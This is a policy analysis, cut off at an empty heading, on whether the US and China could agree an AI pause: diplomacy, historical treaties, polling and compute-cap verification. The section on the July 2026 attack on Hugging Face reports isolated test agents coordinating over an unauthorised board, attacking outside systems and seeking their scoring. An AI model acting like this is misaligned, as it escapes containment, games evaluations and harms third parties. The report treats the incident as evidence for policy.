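| "Minimum guardrails", 19 November | Trump and Xi, by Trump's account | Nothing specific | What "minimum" means |
| Human control of military decisions, 19 November | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account | To keep people involved in major operations | A published text, and any means of checking |

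None of these limits how fast anyone may develop AI or how capable it may become.

After Xi's visit, the US and Chinese governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes side by side. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China's State Council wrote "artificial intelligence". Both texts promised an exchange of views and another by or in November.

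It is hard to establish whether this dialogue has met. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York on 20 September, and their teams also discussed AI (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later called that discussion the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Both governments called the November meeting the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted New York as the first.

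There is no clear evidence that the new dialogue has met on its own. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments still hadn't announced a separate date. Two days later, Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen, and officials may count that as the promised exchange. But accounts of the summit published up to 21 November describe a conversation between the leaders and no separate session of the dialogue.

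Bessent had said in a speech on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, according to Lawder and Freifeld (2026) in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He expected the two sides to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release, but warned that they should have no illusions about their differences. China's public summary didn't mention testing, so sharing methods may have been only an American hope. Sharing them would help prepare for a limit based on capability, since two governments can't enforce such a limit if they measure capability differently.

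The incident channel is the most practical of the September agreements. If an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other, the first government could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before the second retaliated. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had specified which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found the same gaps in November and cites an argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

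Agreeing on those criteria would bring the governments closer to a pause. They would have to decide which kinds of AI failure are serious enough that another country has a right to know, and a treaty that halted development after a dangerous event would need a similar list. For now, the channel only carries warnings, and neither government has to change anything after receiving one.

**The White House Accord.** On 29 September, Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should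 receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord is voluntary, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and thought AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as a success for Trump. Two weeks after Trump ridiculed him, Amodei had got a version of the outside evaluators he wanted, but no coordinated limit on speed. China isn't a party to the accord, so a planner can learn about American policy from it but very little about a global pause.

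**Shenzhen.** Trump told NBC News after the summit that he and Xi thought it would be good to have guardrails, at least at a minimal level. When asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). The agreement on "minimum guardrails" reported in headlines was therefore a shared opinion that some unspecified rules would be welcome.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that in a speech the same day, Trump opposed strong regulation that would control or suppress AI and said he would not allow it. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

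The understanding on military decisions is clearer, but Bessent's description of it varied within a single interview. He first said that people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major" military actions, and finally that no major operation should begin without a person involved. Under the last two versions, a drone could still choose its own target in a small engagement. The understanding broadens one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

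Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, which may be why they could reach it. Neither side falls behind by keeping a general in charge of an attack or by setting up a telephone line for accidents. Amodei had predicted in September that a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses would be the easiest agreement to reach, followed by joint testing, and that a speed limit on AI development would be the hardest. By late November the two governments had agreed to something like such a ban and had begun talking about joint testing.

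### Signs of movement in Beijing

China's public language about AI risk changed during the autumn. On 28 September, two weeks after the "fear-mongering" remark, Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for developing AI well, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xinhua's fuller report, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), adds that he stressed the central role of the United Nations, which Trump wants to keep out of AI governance.

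*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, went much further. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

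The Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials, so an editor there would be unlikely to print a warning about human extinction that senior leaders considered American propaganda. This weakens one of the usual reasons for ruling out a pause, which is that Chinese officials don't take the danger seriously. In the race game set out earlier, enough fear of losing control turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

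Still, the essay is not a policy, and China's government could agree with all of it and conclude that China should develop advanced AI first, since it trusts itself more than American companies. Many Americans have drawn the same conclusion about their own country. Beijing also gains from sounding responsible while Trump rejects international rules, and it risks little by doing so as long as it expects him to refuse. Stronger evidence would be a restriction that slowed Chinese laboratories, or an offer that would embarrass Beijing if Washington accepted it.

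### A refusal or an opening

The events of the autumn can support two quite different forecasts.

One interpretation is that the September refusals matter more than anything the leaders agreed later. Trump could have said he would slow down if China did. He would have risked almost nothing, and if Xi had refused, Xi would have taken the blame. Instead he rejected the idea and called the danger a hoax. Leaders have many reasons to exaggerate their willingness to cooperate, so a refusal is usually more informative than a friendly statement after a summit. Trump may have been protecting his bargaining position before Xi arrived, but he said much the same in Shenzhen two months later.

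This is strong evidence about Trump but weaker evidence about Xi, because the case that Xi refused rests mostly on Guo's answer to a question about something else and on articles in the state press. If Beijing would accept a slowdown on the right terms, the main obstacle is the Trump administration, whose term ends in January 2029, and a forecaster who treats the two refusals as equally well established will underestimate the chance of an agreement under the next president.

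The other forecast is based on how quickly the two governments acted. They seemed to dismiss the subject on 14 September, but within two weeks they had set up a dialogue and an incident channel. If they can move that quickly, a flat refusal one month may not be a good guide to their position the next.

This argument is weak because the dialogue did not reflect a change of mind. Trump and Xi had already agreed to hold one when they met in Beijing in May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder (2026) reports that the two delegations were also planning a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the best models. On 7 September, five days before Amodei's essay, Xinhua carried a foreign ministry response to reports that AI talks would take place within weeks. The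 CEOs' appeal may have added some urgency, but the governments were carrying out an existing plan.

The May agreement does support a more modest optimism. Both governments kept to their plan for talks through a month of insults and after the United States tightened its chip controls in November. Fudan University argued after the Beijing summit that cooperation on AI had promising long-term prospects. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a similar view among analysts of the September meeting, who saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups it created. Regular contact can help the two sides draft a proposal faster after a disaster.

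For now, the refusals suggest that the two countries won't slow down, though the talks suggest that they may cooperate on accidents and misuse. Planners have little reason to rely on a slowdown before 2029, but they would also be wrong to assume that the two governments can't cooperate on AI at all.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they define their minimum guardrails there, for example by naming tests that both countries will run on new models, the talks will have started to affect how companies develop AI. The first forecast will look more likely if they repeat the phrase without defining it, or if the dialogue continues only as an item at the end of trade talks, without the technical staff needed to discuss model testing.

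The incident channel will be tested the first time something goes wrong. An early warning from the country whose system failed would show that its government was willing to admit an embarrassing fact to its rival, which any agreement on pace would require. Silence until journalists found out would show that it wasn't. Changes to export controls would help show whether Washington has begun to treat its lead as negotiable. An offer to sell better chips to data centres that inspectors could monitor would mean that it has, while further restrictions with no offer attached would suggest that it hasn't.

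Asking Beijing directly would be more useful than any of these. Neither Xi nor his ministers have said publicly whether China would accept a verified slowdown that applied equally to both countries and included some relief from chip controls. An American president would risk little by asking, and a clear no would justify much more confidence in the no-pause assumption than the spokesperson's remark does.

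## Whether accidents and public opinion could change the politics

Neither Trump nor Xi has shown much interest in slowing down. A planner who rules out a pause for that reason is assuming that nothing will lead either government to change its position. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on why self-interest might lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, argues that uncontrolled AI is increasingly seen as harmful and that this makes it easier for governments to cooperate. In the race game set out earlier, this change in perception would lower the value of racing alone. But the paper acknowledges that greater concern among researchers and the public doesn't necessarily change policy.

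### What earlier alarms led to

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. Just under eight months after the crisis ended, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between them. On 5 August 1963, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

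They could move that quickly because people had worried about fallout since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated Japanese fishermen and Marshall Islanders, and governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. In early 1963 they still disagreed about inspections, with the Soviet Union willing to accept three a year and the United States wanting seven. They resolved this by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, and both countries kept testing underground for decades.

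The ozone layer is the happier example. In May 1985 three British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Scientists had not yet proved that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) caused the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Here too, diplomacy was already under way. Chemists had warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments had signed a framework convention two months before the British team published.

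Even the bombing of Hiroshima did not lead quickly to limits on nuclear weapons. Within a year, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries accepted no treaty limit on testing until 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not follow a disaster. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and many military planners doubted that the weapons were much use. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme ever known. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

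| Case | Alarm to agreement | Economic value at stake | Ease of detecting violations | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | 8 months | None | Nothing to detect | Two governments |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 9 months | Very low | Easy from a distance | Three nuclear powers; France and China stayed out |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 28 months | Moderate, with substitutes coming | Fairly easy, with few producers | Many governments, a few large chemical companies |
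| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No agreement | High hopes for nuclear power | Hard without inspectors | Two governments above all |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No single alarm | Low for weapons, high for the biology behind them | Very hard | Dozens of governments |
| Frontier AI | Unknown | Extremely high | Disputed | Two governments above all, a few companies |

The hotline closely resembles the US–China incident channel, and neither required either side to give anything up. The test ban resembles a limit on AI in that two rivals that distrusted each other prohibited only what each could see the other doing. But atmospheric tests had no commercial value, and both countries could keep testing in another way. An AI developer that moved its work out of inspectors' sight would defeat the purpose of a pause.

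The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can restrict a profitable product before the science is settled. As in AI, a few companies mattered most, and the protocol pressured countries outside it by restricting trade with them. But DuPont, the largest CFC producer, made most of its money from other products and expected to sell the substitutes, while frontier AI companies have no substitute to sell. Also, no army wanted CFCs for a decisive advantage over its enemies, as some may want AI.

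AI looks most like atomic energy in 1946 in its military value and expected civilian benefits. At that time, one country was ahead and the other feared that an agreement would keep it behind. The biological convention shows the danger of hidden work. Frontier training should be easier to find than a germ laboratory because it needs far more equipment, but software is easier to move abroad than a fermenter. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. That seems right based on AI's economic value alone.

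Both successful limits, on nuclear testing and on ozone-depleting chemicals, came out of negotiations that had started before the alarm. The missile crisis and the ozone hole persuaded governments to finish those negotiations. If an AI accident happened in 2027, Washington and Beijing would have only a few rounds of talks behind them and no draft agreement, which is closer to where the test ban stood in 1958 than in 1962.

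### The attack on Hugging Face

There has already been one serious public alarm about AI. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) on cybersecurity problems. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scoring them. Amodei wrote that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

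Congress produced proposals almost at once. On 23 July, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that senators were demanding information from OpenAI by September. A group of senators was also drafting a broader law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

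It isn't clear how much of this the accident caused. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites people close to the Senate negotiations who said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI would get out of control. His warning may have had more effect because of what had happened in July, but a planner shouldn't attribute the whole response to one event.

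By 16 September the Senate effort had almost no chance of passing anything before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Two weeks later, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the elections.

Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators at a hearing on 30 September split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Altman declined to appear. On 29 September, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California, asking the court to bar its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the case meritless.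 In November the state of California also sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Both the hearing and the lawsuits treat the incident as a matter of hacking and negligence. People who see it that way will want liability and better security, neither of which requires limiting how capable AI may become. An accident becomes an argument for a compute cap only if it looks like a result of capability itself.

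By early December, some lawmakers had made that connection. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, much as the Trump administration already does in practice. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, make developers keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

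This would be a legal speed limit, which nobody in Congress seemed close to proposing when the 2023 letter appeared. It would be a law for American developers, not a treaty. Hashim and colleagues point out that only one Republican backs it and that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would need two-thirds of both houses. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

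**Company policy.** Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to pace the frontier, so it helped bring about Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. The next day, Altman said on television that the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. The White House Accord came the same day, and Rugaber and colleagues note that companies had already taken or promised some of its steps. The accord has since gained a little force, because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

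The United Nations panel devoted its first brief to the attack. The attack may also have encouraged the United States and China to set up their incident channel, though they had been planning talks on AI since May.

Everything in force by early December was voluntary, or an executive measure aimed at American companies, or a means of communication. That favours the view that warnings lead to voluntary measures. These may even make limits less likely for a while, since Trump can point to the accord when asked what he has done.

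However, less than five months had passed since the attack. If binding limits took as long to follow it as the test ban took to follow the missile crisis, they would come in April 2027. On the Montreal timeline, they would come in November 2028. The attack was also a very mild alarm by comparison. Governments that set no binding limits after an incident in which nobody was hurt might set some after one that shut down hospitals. If the SAFE AI Act or something like it became law in 2027, the July attack would look like the start of the usual sequence, in which talks and promises come before limits.

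A worse accident could also push governments away from a pause. If a Chinese company's AI agents crippled an American power grid, Washington might take it for an attack and retaliate, or bring its own laboratories under military control and tell them to go faster. A government might also conceal an accident at home, as Soviet officials did at Sverdlovsk, and then it would change nobody's mind abroad. An accident would be most likely to lead to a pause if both governments could see it clearly, neither could blame it on the other, and better security would obviously not have prevented it, but few plausible accidents meet all these conditions.

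### What Americans tell pollsters

American pollsters asked about AI many times in September 2026. The most reliable poll is AP-NORC's, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), because AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll of likely voters, and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll that an advocacy group commissioned.

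| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September, margin of error 2.9 points | Is AI in the United States developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, late September | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI, "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |
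| *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters, 15–16 September, margin of error 4 points | Which matters most in AI, safety or innovation? | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Advocacy group's poll, in Gold | 1,502 registered voters, September | Is AI moving too fast? Which of 13 issues matter to you? | Half said too fast; AI came last of the 13 |

The questions in the middle column are paraphrases, apart from the quoted definition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly summarised a poll published on 18 September as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. So public opinion is closer to pacing than to a global pause. The 58% who oppose superintelligence might accept a ban on that alone, though some may object to companies building it but trust a government to do so.

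Majorities of both parties in the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten wanted the government to keep AI under human control. Competition with China, Trump's main argument against slowing down, therefore seems to matter less to voters than to him. A president who wanted to negotiate with Beijing would have some room to do it.

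But a president could have had much the same support in 2023. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a survey from the time of the open letter in which about 60% of respondents supported a six-month pause. The survey's wording differs too much from that of the 2026 polls for the results to show a trend, but together they show that a majority can favour a pause for years without getting one.

### Why support isn't priority

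The poll in which AI came last of 13 issues helps to explain this. Its sponsor was a new organisation set up by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. The result is more credible because the organisation would surely have preferred a higher ranking.

A voter who tells a pollster in September that AI is moving too fast may choose a senator in November because of prices, health care or immigration, without ever learning what either candidate thinks about AI. Politicians know this, and they also know that an AI company, whose whole business depends on how AI is regulated, will remember how they voted. Sixty-four per cent support can therefore count for less than the support of a small group that decides its votes and donations on one issue.

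The questions in the table also don't ask whether people would accept a treaty with China, later medical treatments or a fall in their pension fund in return for slower AI. Support would probably drop if they did, though these polls don't show by how much. Some people may also have been thinking of their jobs. A truck driver who fears automated trucks can agree that AI is moving too fast and be satisfied with a law that protects drivers.

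Neither party has yet gained an advantage on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. That might discourage both parties from campaigning on it, or it might tempt an ambitious candidate to do so in 2028. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll for their own publication in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. A rise from last place in lists of issues would be better evidence that AI is becoming a priority than another poll showing that people are worried.

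### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, many Americans voted against the AI industry. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, most of which would restrict construction, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes are better evidence than a poll of how much people care, since people had to turn out and the measures have consequences. But they are poor evidence of support for a pause. Capital B, a news outlet that covered the campaigns, reported that opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Someone with those concerns may be happy for the same data centre to be built two states away, where it would train the same model.

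Trump's response in September assumed that financial benefits could overcome such opposition. According to Rugaber and colleagues, he said companies would give more money to local schools or help cut energy costs, and warned that the data centres would otherwise go overseas or elsewhere. An offer like that might satisfy a town worried about its bills, but it would not address concerns about superintelligence.

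The votes could still affect the politics of a pause indirectly. If enough towns refuse, companies will have to build more slowly or pay more, which is a weak, unplanned form of pacing. Local campaigners may also ally with people who want national limits, as opponents of fallout allied with opponents of nuclear weapons in the 1950s. But American restrictions that pushed construction abroad would make a compute cap harder to negotiate, because more governments would have to join.

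### Chinese opinion

There is much less evidence from China. The survey most relevant to frontier risks, from 2024, had 1,028 valid responses, about half each from Tsinghua University and Peking University, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*. A summary of the survey with the same title reports that 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and about 85% thought the government should regulate it.

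Many of these students will become officials and engineers, so their views matter more than their number suggests. But they aren't a representative sample of the Chinese public, and someone can want regulation and still want China to win. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a broader survey in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45% of Americans. It adds that in a country where people remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s, apparent enthusiasm for AI may really be fear of being left behind.

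Another reason for caution, according to Lawfare, is that the Chinese government censors criticism of its AI policy. People who rarely read about the dangers are less likely to mention them, and some may not tell a pollster what they think. Chinese leaders also don't face elections, so a planner would learn more from the *Qiushi* essay on loss of control than from any of these percentages. The same censorship could let the Party change the public mood quickly if it decided that a slowdown was in China's interest.

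### Forecasts of a pause

As of early December 2026, no good forecast of a global pause seems to be available. A useful one would estimate the chance that both the United States and China join a binding limit on frontier development by a given date. It would come from an expert panel or a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, where many people estimate the chance of precisely defined events and build up a record of accuracy. The nearest substitute is the 5–20% chance that *AI 2040* gave in July for its Plan A or something like it. But that estimate comes from the people who wrote the plan, and "something like it" could cover much less than a pause.

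People who say a pause is extremely unlikely are giving their own judgement, and they may have different events in mind. Better forecasts would help, but low probabilities are hard to check. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 5%, the event will usually not happen, and that outcome does little to show which forecast was more accurate.

It helps to estimate the chance of a pause separately with and without a severe accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a severe accident has a 30% chance of happening before 2029, and that the chance of a pause is 15% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 4.5% plus 0.7%, or about 5%, and nearly nine-tenths of it depends on the accident. A forecaster who looked only at the politics of late 2026 would have said 1%. If the chance of a pause after a severe accident were only 3%, the overall chance would be about 1.6%.

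Two people can agree about Trump, Xi and the polls and still differ threefold on the chance of a pause, because they disagree about what governments would do in the months after a disaster. There are only a handful of past cases to judge from. A forecasting platform could ask about this directly, for example whether the United States and China would sign a binding limit within a year of an AI accident that killed more than a hundred people.

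## Whether a pause or compute cap could be checked and would hold

An accident might persuade Washington and Beijing to stop, but neither would stop for long without a way to check on the other. Some people think a pause would be technically unworkable even if it were politically possible, because inspectors couldn't tell whether a country was complying and a cap on computing power would constrain AI development less each year as algorithms improved. These are separate problems, since even a perfectly enforced cap might no longer prevent anything dangerous after a few years.

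### MIRI's rules and inspectors

The most detailed rules are in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require monitoring of those above 10^22, and limit further training of existing models to 10^23. It would also limit unsupervised hardware by requiring any connected group of chips with a combined computing speed above that of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a facility that the government had declared.

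Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 H100s to fit the training limits. That many chips would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the threshold for the ban. Hobbyists and small firms could therefore carry on without permission, while an illegal run on unsupervised chips would be very slow.

Each government would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips, move them into declared facilities and register them. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A training run between the two thresholds could begin only after an American and a Chinese inspector had both approved it in writing, on site.

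Under MIRI's draft, if the United States suspected a secret site in China, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the US–China executive council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so China could block it. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to compensate for this veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no such veto, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out, though no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection under it. Negotiators would probably find the inspection clause the hardest to settle, since inspections and vetoes also divided the United States and the Soviet Union over the Baruch Plan.

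### Counting chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that this would be enough to keep new chips under control for now. China's growing domestic chip industry makes tracking somewhat harder, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

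Chips already sold are a bigger problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to specific facilities, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites.

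Even if governments found 98.5% of the 20.2 million existing chips, as in *AI 2040*, about 300,000 would still be missing. If they were all as fast as H100s and ran together for a month, they could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, 300 times MIRI's limit. This calculation is pessimistic because the missing chips would probably belong to many different owners. The number of hidden chips would also fall over time, since AI chips usually last only a few years.

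Governments could practise verifying a pause or compute cap by enforcing export controls on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that American officials inspect data centres by video, or ask buyers at short notice to send back particular chips. They could also time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server, because a quick reply shows the chip is near the server. These methods use existing technology, and experience with them would help anyone designing a treaty. But there is no public record of the United States and China trying them on each other's data centres.

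### Finding hidden data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites because of its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test of a program that classified satellite images. The program recognised every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, about the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Nobody was trying to hide these sites. If a government were trying to hide one, inspectors couldn't rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

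At a realistic speed, 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, but they would need eight years to reach the 10^27 FLOP limit that Aguirre and Miotti propose. Satellites could therefore help a lot in enforcing a high cap but rather little in enforcing a low one.

Power meters can reveal smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) considers a developer who spreads a training run over many small sites, which is called distributed training. Normally the chips sit in one building because they have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods let each site work alone for a while and exchange results only occasionally, though training this way is somewhat less efficient. MIRI would ban research into such methods because they make a cap harder to enforce.

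Even 16 H100s, with their cooling, draw about as much electricity as 20 American households, around the clock. Parshall concludes that utilities could rule out homes and would easily notice most sites that had their own meter. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at 4,000 sites, by Parshall's estimate, each using about as much as 16 H100s. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

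Some sites would share the supply of a larger business, and inspectors would have to visit those in person. If *k* hidden sites are scattered among *N* candidate buildings and inspectors visit *n* at random, the chance that they miss every hidden site is roughly (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*. Parshall estimates that finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP within two years on the smallest sites would take about 130 of them, among 235,000 candidates in the United States. About 5,300 visits over the two years, or fewer than 3,000 a year, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The American workplace safety agency already makes about 30,000 visits a year.

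Catching a smaller run, of 10^25 FLOP, would take many more visits, about 24,000 a year, or 40,000 on less favourable assumptions. MIRI's limit is ten times lower still, and random visits would be close to useless against a run just above it. Parshall also assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data. American officials may trust their own utilities' figures, but they would hardly accept China's without a way to check them.

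### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a new model or serving an old one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six ways of checking, which they call layers. Three use technology:

- Security features inside the chips could record what they have been doing.
- Devices attached to the cables between chips could copy the data that passes through, so that inspectors could compare it with the work the operator declared.
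- Sensors could measure power use. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted, then check whether all of it added up to the activity the sensors had recorded.

The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Each layer is meant to be able to expose a violation even if the others fail.

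Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until engineers have solved a long list of problems, such as how to confirm that a chip matches its published design. They call for pilot programmes and for experts to try to break the systems before anyone relies on them. They consider only operations that use thousands of chips for months, which are easier to check than clusters just above MIRI's limit of 16.

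Researchers have made some progress since. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would be simpler than attaching a device to every server. The paper was presented at a machine-learning conference, though, and its method would still have to withstand a government's attempts to defeat it.

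Until verification technology is ready, MIRI's draft would station inspectors in data centres, helped by tamper-proof cameras. If the inspectors still couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. A pause could therefore be checked even with immature technology, but it would be more disruptive. A company might lose the use of a data centre that was running only permitted work, and people would lose some of the services it provided.

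### Asking the people who would know

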